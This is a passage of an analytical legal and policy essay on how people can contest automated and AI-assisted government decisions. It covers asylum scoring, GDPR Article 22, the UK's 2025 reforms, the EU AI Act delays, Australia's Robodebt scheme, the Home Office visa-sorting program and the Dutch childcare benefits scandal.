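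The SCHUFA ruling would be harder to apply to a program that only summarises the asylum interview. Although an official may rely on the summary just as heavily, the program produces no score or recommendation. This difficulty may be why the legal opinion on the Home Office's tools was based mainly on general duties of fairness.

If the woman won either argument, the office would have to explain the score. It might tell her that she lost points for giving two different dates for an arrest, and that she would have scored 61 if the dates had matched. She could then check the recording for an interpreter's mistake. But a breach of Article 22 does not prove that she is a refugee. The likely remedy would be a new decision with proper human involvement, which could be another refusal.

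### Human checks on airline passenger data

The Court has been more specific about human review in a case on airline passengers. EU countries run passenger records through automated checks to find possible terrorists and serious criminals, and a special unit in each country then reviews the matches. According to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, an article by the digital rights group EDRi, five out of six people flagged by the automated checks were wrongly identified.

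*Ligue des droits humains* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) allowed the system to continue only under strict conditions. Staff must review every match individually, using clear and objective criteria, and keep records so that others can check whether they acted lawfully. If the human reviewer and the program disagree, the authorities must give preference to the human's result. According to the Court's press release, *The Court considers that respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers* (2022), the system also may not use machine learning that can change its own criteria without human review.

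These rules would prohibit the two-minute approval unless the official had already reviewed the case. But passenger reviewers have more reason than asylum officials to look for errors, because they know that most matches are wrong. An asylum official who has heard that a program is right 87 per cent of the time will expect to agree with it.

The ruling also requires that the affected person be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not show her the criteria at that stage. In court, both she and the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program operates. The only exception, for threats to state security, applies to her but not to the judge.

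The judgment interprets the law on passenger data, so these conditions do not directly bind an asylum office. However, the Court based them partly on fundamental rights that also protect asylum seekers, and it took the point about understanding the criteria from an earlier case on visa refusals. A lawyer could reasonably ask a court to extend the conditions to asylum.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

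Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions.

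Organisations that make significant automated decisions about people must tell them, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. For decisions that use sensitive data, the law remains closer to the old ban on automated decisions, so the Home Office could not simply automate asylum refusals.

The new wording makes it easier to argue that a signature is not enough, but the Act does not define "meaningful". It only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not, so a government could classify quick approvals by its own officials as meaningful.

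The UK's information regulator, the ICO, proposes a demanding test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The human reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result before it affects the person. Spot checks are not enough, because the test applies to every decision. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. The two-minute approval would probably fail this test unless the official could show that he had examined the evidence earlier.

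In 2019, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply this idea inconsistently.

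The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Until that code exists, lawyers can cite the draft guidance, but it isn't binding on judges.

The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The official's two minutes would therefore be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated, even if he never looked at the evidence.

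### What the AI Act requires of asylum systems

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers software that assists officials as well as software that decides alone. It classifies several kinds of migration software as high-risk, including lie detectors, programs that assess the risk a traveller poses, and programs that help officials examine asylum applications or judge the reliability of evidence. The invented scoring program would be high-risk, and Germany's dialect-recognition software probably would be too.

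A listed program is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not pose a significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. Programs that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. The developer initially decides whether the exemption applies.

Interview summaries could fall inside or outside this exception. The Act's preamble gives text processing and the translation of initial documents as examples of preparatory work, and a developer could argue that summarising is similar. But the exception is meant for software that does not materially influence the outcome, and a summary that leaves out an arrest can materially influence an asylum decision.

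The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Authorities must assign oversight to people with suitable training and power. These duties address overseers' ignorance and lack of power, but the experiments on oversight suggest that people also reject good advice because of their own preferences. The Act also does not set a minimum time for reviewing a case.

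The Act's right to an explanation could be more useful than the GDPR's for most asylum seekers. It covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system even if a human made the final choice, so the woman in the example would not have to prove that the official's approval was meaningless. The authority must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Her lawyer, however, would struggle to find out about the program independently. The Act creates a public register of high-risk systems, but puts those used for asylum, migration and law enforcement in a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. Secrecy may be justified for some details of police software, but it is harder to justify hiding that an asylum office uses a translation or scoring tool.

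Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them just in time. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the related right to an explanation | Yes |
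| UK rules on automated decisions | Yes, since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk classification and human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: telling people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: right to an explanation | Uncertain |
| AI Act: registration of asylum systems | Uncertain |

The last two rows are uncertain because of how the Act is organised. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date covers the first three sections of the third chapter, while the right to an explanation and the duty to register are in other parts of the Act. ComplexDiscovery reports that the general start date of August 2026 still applies to duties the amendment did not substantially move. An applicant could therefore claim an explanation now, but the authority could answer that no system is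 legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

Software already in use may get even longer. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into line.

### Using these rights without a lawyer

Under the GDPR, an authority must tell people about solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. But the authority itself judges whether a decision was solely automated. If it believes its officials make the real decisions, it will not send a notice, and the applicant will not know there is anything to dispute. The AI Act's duty to tell people when a high-risk system helped decide their case would solve much of this problem, but the EU has postponed that duty.

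According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), British organisations that accept that a decision was automated must explain which aspects of the person's case influenced the result and how to contest it. A general privacy notice is not enough. The explanation would help someone who can read it or find someone to translate it.

The burden of proof is more favourable to applicants because the GDPR requires organisations to show that they handled personal data lawfully, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in SCHUFA. An applicant can also complain to a data protection authority without hiring a lawyer, as the Austrian phone customer did, and the authority can demand records that she could not obtain herself. But this burden concerns only the use of her data. She normally still has to establish her asylum claim, and she may lose it even if the office broke data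 protection law.

Neither Article 22 nor its British replacement suspends a decision while someone contests it. The ICO's draft gives organisations a month to respond to a request for review, and two more months if the case is complex. By then, a refused applicant may have missed the deadline for an asylum appeal. She would need to request a review and file an appeal at the same time, and someone without a lawyer could easily mistake the review for the appeal. Asylum law determines whether she can stay in the meantime. EU countries generally let people stay during a first appeal, but there are exceptions, including for some fast-track claims.

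The human reviewer also does not have to be independent. Both the EU and British rules refer to human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation responsible for the decision. The ICO's draft says that reviewers should be qualified, have access to the original facts and consider new evidence from the person. Such a review could quickly correct a mistranslated date, but the reviewer might work for the same manager as the official who approved the refusal, and under the same targets. In 2019, the ICO said that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the software, and the dismissal of American immigration judges shows why they need that confidence.

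In its passenger-data ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union let the passenger units review their own automated matches. But if the police later want a passenger's records, a court or an independent authority normally has to approve the request first, and that authority must be a third party free from outside influence. The ruling therefore requires more independence for access to someone's travel records than Article 22 requires for reviewing an automated refusal.

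### From explanations to evidence

Better explanations would not solve all these problems. Stewart argues in *Beyond Explanation* (2026) that a person can understand a decision perfectly and still have no way to show that it was wrong. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot tell from the score whether the program used the right data.

Stewart identifies five ways a challenge can fail. The person may not know the reason for the decision, may have no evidence to test that reason, may have nowhere to appeal, may face a reviewer with no clear standards, or may win without getting the error corrected. Stewart proposes to address the lack of evidence by letting people submit changed versions of their own data to test whether the system's result changes.

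The idea builds on work on contestability by design, which means planning for challenges while building a system. In 2023, Kars Alfrink and colleagues proposed features such as explanations, channels for requesting human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. An asylum office following this approach might link every sentence of an AI summary to the transcript and show the applicant the summary before deciding. This could prevent errors that she would otherwise have to challenge on appeal. But the approach depends on the office choosing to build such features, while Stewart wants people to have a legal right to evidence.

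Under Stewart's proposal, a person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to the program, and could run up to 50 tests on it without seeing its internal workings. In a hypothetical example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 and finds that a later graduation year would have raised her score to 0.71. If a change turned a rejection into an acceptance, she would have grounds for an appeal and the employer would have to justify the difference, but the decision would not be reversed automatically. The right would also apply when software only advised a human official. If the official relied on the score, he should be able to defend it, and if he did not, the office should explain why it uses the program.

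To support the argument, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms, 120 of which had ended. People who got at least partial access to evidence won 101 of 109 cases, while those without access won 1 of 11. Good explanations seemed to make no difference. In four cases, people received detailed explanations but no other evidence, and they lost all four.

These figures are a poor guide to how often evidence would change the result for other people. Stewart acknowledges that strong cases are more likely both to gain access and to win. The sample also included published enforcement actions and large settlements, which counted as successes, so the high success rate was partly a result of how Stewart found the cases. One person did all the coding, and the seven fields covered did not include asylum. The better argument for the proposal is that a person cannot check a calculation without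 seeing or testing its inputs.

Tests would need different rules in asylum cases. A job applicant's name or age should usually not affect her score, but an asylum seeker's nationality, religion and ethnic group may be the basis of her claim. If changing "Syrian" to "Jordanian" lowers the score, the program may be working properly. It would be more useful to test the effect of correcting a disputed date, restoring something the summary left out, or rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. If any of these changes raised the woman's score from 22 to 61, a reviewer would have good reason to reconsider her claim.

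### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Stewart expects few people to use the right, because Americans dispute their credit records at a rate of about 4 per cent a year. Asylum seekers have far more to lose, and in Australia they went to court over most of the Fast Track reviews that they could challenge. Rerunning a program costs little, but interpreters and advisers cost much more. Stewart proposes publicly funded testing services, standard sets of tests and plain-language reports. The proposed language requirement covers only languages spoken by more than 5 per cent of those affected, which would exclude many asylum seekers. The 30 days to request access would also be useless to someone with a seven-day appeal deadline, unless the deadline stopped while she waited for the results.

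Authorities and companies may object that testing would expose their methods. Stewart answers that people would see only how the score responds to changes, and that licensed representatives could run the tests in sensitive areas such as fraud detection and national security. Courts could also examine secret material themselves, as the EU judges required in the Austrian credit case. These safeguards would protect the method better than full disclosure, but applicants would again depend on professionals.

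Gaming the program is a more serious problem in asylum than Stewart's account suggests. The limit of 50 tests is meant to stop anyone working out exactly what the program rewards. But if 1,000 refused applicants shared their results, they would have up to 50,000 tests between them. Smugglers or dishonest advisers could use the results to coach people on which details to include. Stewart also wants people to share patterns in their results, because this can reveal discrimination. An independent body could reduce the risk by running the tests itself and allowing only neutral rewording and corrections supported by the existing record or new evidence.

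Organisations could also cheat by making a program behave better when it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, records of any difference between test and normal operation, and penalties for treating test queries differently. An asylum authority would also have to keep the version of the program that assessed each claim. Otherwise, an applicant might test an updated version that no longer made the mistake in her case.

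## Robodebt: individual appeals succeeded while the system continued

Hundreds of people convinced an Australian tribunal that the government had not properly shown they owed it money, but officials kept using the same automated method on everyone else. The scheme, known as Robodebt, concerned welfare payments rather than asylum. But like asylum seekers, the people it affected could not take their case elsewhere, and many had little money and few records.

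### How averaging created debts

Australians who receive benefits while doing casual or part-time work often have to report their income each fortnight, because it can reduce their payment. From 2015, the Department of Human Services automatically compared these reports with the earnings employers had reported to the tax office. The tax figures were totals for longer periods, so the software spread them evenly across the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported, the department asked her to explain the difference. If she did not reply, or the department did not accept her explanation, it demanded repayment.

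Averaging does little harm to someone who earns the same wage all year. But suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the financial year, then loses her job. She claims benefits only in the second half and truthfully reports no income. If the tax record shows only an annual total, the software divides $26,000 by 26 fortnights:

| Income per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefits) |
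|---|---|---|
| Actual | $2,000 | $0 |
| Assumed by the software | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The software therefore counts $13,000 as income she hid while on benefits. Suppose, using invented figures, that her benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. An income of $1,000 would reduce it by $425 (0.5 × 850), so over 13 fortnights she would appear to owe $5,525. The department also added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", because it assumed that overpayments were the recipient's fault. She would get a bill for $6,077.50 when she owed nothing.

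Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court. According to Austaxpolicy, she worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and then started studying, but the department averaged her wages over the whole year.

Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, contrasts Robodebt with the earlier process, in which compliance officers examined the most suspicious cases by hand and often asked the person and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the department stopped using its powers to question employers and left recipients to disprove the figure. Some debts dated back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might have needed payslips from a job she had left more than five years earlier.

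The law required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income and allowed exceptions only as a last resort in very rare cases. Government lawyers had warned in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income was inconsistent with the legislation. Beach (2026) found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

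Some of these people had been overpaid. When the department recalculated their debts properly, it found that some owed at least as much as it had already collected. Averaging was unlawful because it could not distinguish them from people who owed nothing.

### Fewer than one in 300 went to the tribunal

Between July 2016 and March 2018, only 450 people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, according to the Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018). Of the 416 cases it had decided, the tribunal left 265 debts unchanged, varied 10 and set aside 141.

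The department played down the 141 defeats. SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* reported that, according to a spokeswoman, they made up less than 0.1 per cent of the reviews that had ended in a debt. The department had therefore raised more than 141,000 debts, and fewer than one in 300 had led to an appeal. The low percentage reflected how few people appealed, so it is weak evidence that the other debts were sound.

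The tribunal's one-in-three reversal rate was also misleading. Some of the 265 debts it left unchanged may have been genuine, but other people may have lost their appeals because they could not find old payslips or because the tribunal member accepted averaging. The department had already admitted sending notices to 20,000 people who turned out to owe less than it claimed, or nothing.

### Why 431 rulings did not stop the scheme

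A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. According to Kyrou, it found that from 2016 to 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging as a basis for a debt in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. Some of the 431 decisions held that the debts were unlawful.

The tribunal's first tier made these decisions after private hearings, which the department normally did not attend. Each decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish them, partly to protect privacy, so a person who received a debt notice in 2018 could not find out that others had already won with the same argument.

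Either side could ask the second tier to reconsider a case, and the tribunal usually published second-tier decisions. But someone who had won had no reason to appeal, so a ruling against averaging would reach the second tier only if the department took it there, which it never did. In May 2018, its lawyers advised against challenging one ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

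The department had a strong financial reason to accept these defeats quietly. The average debt was about $4,070, so losing one case cost little, while a public ruling against averaging threatened the entire $1.763 billion.

In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney tried to get the department to defend its method by ordering it to answer specific legal questions and inviting it to the hearing. The department did not attend, left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department decided that it had no grounds to appeal, but it did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, although its duty to litigate fairly required it to do so.

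The royal commission said the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", The Canberra Times reported. The department justified this by correctly pointing out that tribunal members disagreed with one another, but their disagreement was a good reason to ask for a ruling that would settle the question.

Senior officials may not have known how often the department was losing. The law required its head to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but the royal commission found that nobody had passed on the rulings against averaging. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Someone could have recorded the reason for each defeat and counted how often each recurred, so that senior officials did not need to read every ruling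 themselves.

### The test case and the class action

Public criticism led the department to pause the scheme in January 2017 and make changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The department then resumed the scheme and still cited the Ombudsman's findings in its defence a year later. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

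Litigation finally ended the scheme, in a court whose rulings the government could not ignore. Even there, the department could try to avoid a ruling by dropping the debt. In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton brought a test case, a lawsuit meant to settle a question for many people. The department then reduced her debt to zero, which left little for the court to decide. Amato brought the next test case. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and in November the government admitted in Amato's case that her debt was unlawful.

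That month, other recipients began a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. It later cancelled the existing debts and promised to repay what it had collected, including from people who had never complained. By then, people billed in 2016 had waited at least three years.

### Compensation and accountability

The class action first settled in 2021 for about $112 million. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen, including evidence of what officials had known. Two class members used this evidence to seek an appeal against the settlement, and their challenge led to a new settlement. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further sum of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation.

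People can generally choose a fixed payment of $1,750 if the government collected money from them on these debts. Those who paid nothing, and those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount collected, can get $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. Relatives can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a Robodebt contributed to. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028.

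Unlike the refunds, this money goes only to people who registered. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 did, less than 30 per cent of those who had received unlawful debts. The $112 million had gone to people the government had collected money from, so some of those who missed the 2026 deadline have received a refund and some compensation, while others have only had their debt cancelled.

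Few individuals have faced consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution, because much of its evidence would be inadmissible in a criminal court. It cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when cabinet approved the scheme.

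### Britain's visa-sorting program

Robodebt's victims knew they had been billed, and some could see that the income figure was wrong. People whose visa applications the British Home Office sorted by computer between 2015 and 2020 had much less information with which to challenge a decision.

The program rated applications green, amber or red. Officials still made the decisions, but they examined red applications more sceptically and refused them far more often. The Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities whose applications automatically received a red rating. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, argued that this was racial discrimination and that it reinforced itself, because officials refused more people from the listed countries and those refusals then became evidence that the countries were risky.

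The Home Office had a reason to sort applications, since it could not examine all of them equally closely and rates of overstaying may differ between nationalities. But closer scrutiny can produce more refusals even when the applicants are no different. Suppose officials would refuse 10 of every 100 applicants from a country after an ordinary check, but refuse 30 when the program marks them red. The rating then causes 20 of the 30 refusals, but no refused applicant can tell whether hers is one of the 20. Her letter may cite too little money in the bank, and that may be true. To detect the rating's effect, she would need to know her rating and how officials treated similar applicants from other countries.

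The two organisations sought judicial review of the system itself, so they did not have to prove that the rating had changed any particular result. In August 2020, the Home Office withdrew the program before a court could rule. It promised to redesign the process but did not accept the allegations. Future applicants benefited, but people already refused got no judgment they could use to reopen their cases.

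### When the courts agree with the agency

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people who appealed usually lost. The tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit from thousands of families, often over small mistakes such as failing to pay part of their own contribution. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) notes that the authority's software also treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors.

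Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, held that the law required these all-or-nothing demands. Lower courts followed its published rulings, so publication did not help the families and showed that public rulings can spread a court's mistakes as easily as its corrections. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament kept up the pressure, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

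### What happened in 43 other disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues studied how institutions respond when people challenge their AI systems. They found 87 possible cases in earlier research, news reports and a database of AI incidents, and selected 43 in which someone had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation.

They identified four kinds of challenger: affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional organisations, and regulators. Individuals mostly sought a remedy for their own loss, while public-interest groups often combined similar cases or acted for people who could not easily prove individual harm. Institutions responded by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, trying to restrict who could sue, defending the software, keeping the software secret, or offering limited concessions and delaying the rest.

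Three disputes over public decisions ended very differently:

| System | How officials responded | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Home-care hours in Arkansas | Called the algorithm more objective than people; told plaintiffs to use internal procedures first | Back payments and exceptions for some people; the state resisted audits but eventually abandoned the algorithm |
| Care budgets in Idaho | Claimed that the formula was a trade secret | A 2017 settlement required a replacement, still incomplete in 2026 |
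| UK school exam grades | Defended the system as robust | The government withdrew the grades within the year |

Officials in both Arkansas and Australia compensated individuals while defending the systems that had harmed them. The Idaho plaintiffs could not examine the formula, so they argued that the state had given them no fair chance to contest its cuts. The court agreed, but winning did not ensure that the state would carry out the settlement. The exam dispute ended quickly partly because the government could easily use teachers' assessments instead. Pi and colleagues conclude that publicity and alliances help most when the harm is clear, the institution has a workable alternative, and someone can enforce the result.

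The study cannot show how often challenges succeed, because Pi and colleagues deliberately chose well-documented, high-impact disputes. They used search terms such as "lawsuit" and "protest", and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed anything different. A system like the British visa program, whose effects applicants could hardly notice, would enter such a sample only if an organisation had uncovered it.

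### Looking for patterns across appeals

If hundreds of appeals reveal the same fault, a court could in principle notice it without a campaign group pointing it out. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, which is based partly on a study of US disability benefits, calls this "problem-oriented oversight". It argues that judges who see many appeals from one agency can identify a biased adjudicator or misleading official guidance and press the agency to deal with it, as well as correcting single errors and setting precedents. It proposes that courts collect simple data on their cases to do this more systematically.

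Because the cases that reach a court are not a random sample, they are better evidence that a fault exists than of how common it is. If 100 people win their appeals and the agency made the same mistake in 60 of those cases, a judge cannot conclude that this mistake accounts for 60 per cent of all the agency's errors. But the repetition is good evidence of a fault in the agency's procedure, and the agency's records may show how many other people are affected.

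Courts will miss faults that hardly anyone appeals against. In 2013, US disability claimants took 18,779 decisions to federal court, equal to about 3 per cent of the decisions the agency's judges made that year. For Medicare hearings, the share was about 0.03 per cent, according to the article. Only claimants can appeal in the disability system, so the courts see almost none of the claims that the agency approved. With so few ordinary approvals for comparison, federal judges may find it hard to tell how strong a refused claim is.

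An agency can also prevent courts from ruling on a fault by conceding cases. The US disability agency asks for about 15 per cent of court cases back each year because its lawyers cannot defend the decisions. Conceding is a good way to correct errors quickly, but judges looking for patterns should count concessions as well as reversals. Otherwise, an agency could hide its worst fault by conceding every case that involved it.

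### From one ruling to everyone affected

Australia has tried to make it harder for agencies to ignore repeated defeats. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal publish those with wider implications. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* advises every agency whose decisions the tribunal reviews to learn from its rulings.

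The new Administrative Review Tribunal must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy. The president must also report systemic problems to ministers, and can send a case that raises such a problem to a senior panel. Most tribunal members must then take the panel's decision into account in similar cases. The tribunal can make an agency attend a hearing, so a department could no longer avoid questions as it did in Carney's case.

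Kyrou, a judge who led the old tribunal when Parliament was considering these changes, is confident that the changes together would prevent another Robodebt. He thinks that with them the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. But he accepts that the department could have avoided a ruling by the panel. The safeguards also depend on someone at the tribunal noticing the pattern and the president treating it as important.

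A stricter rule would give an agency a fixed time to either appeal against a ruling on its general method or apply that ruling to everyone in the same position. An agency that believed a tribunal member was wrong could still argue the point, but only in public. If it conceded several cases involving the same method, it would have to explain why it was still using that method on other people. But agencies might then fight individual appeals harder, so people without lawyers would need help when a case became a test of the whole system.

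Such a rule could correct far more decisions than better appeals alone. Suppose an agency wrongly bills 10,000 people and one person in 300 appeals. A perfect tribunal would correct about 33 bills. If its rulings made the agency recheck every bill produced by the same method, the other 9,967 people would benefit without having to understand the law or file anything. Software can make this easier, because an agency with proper records can list every case in which the program used the faulty method.

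In asylum, this would work best for errors that many cases share, such as a false statement in a country note or a dialect program that often misidentifies one group. It would help less when an official misjudges one person's honesty, because that error is little evidence of a mistake in anyone else's case. The agency would also have to stop removing people while it rechecked their cases. The Australian government could refund a debt years later, but nothing equivalent can be done for someone already returned to persecution.
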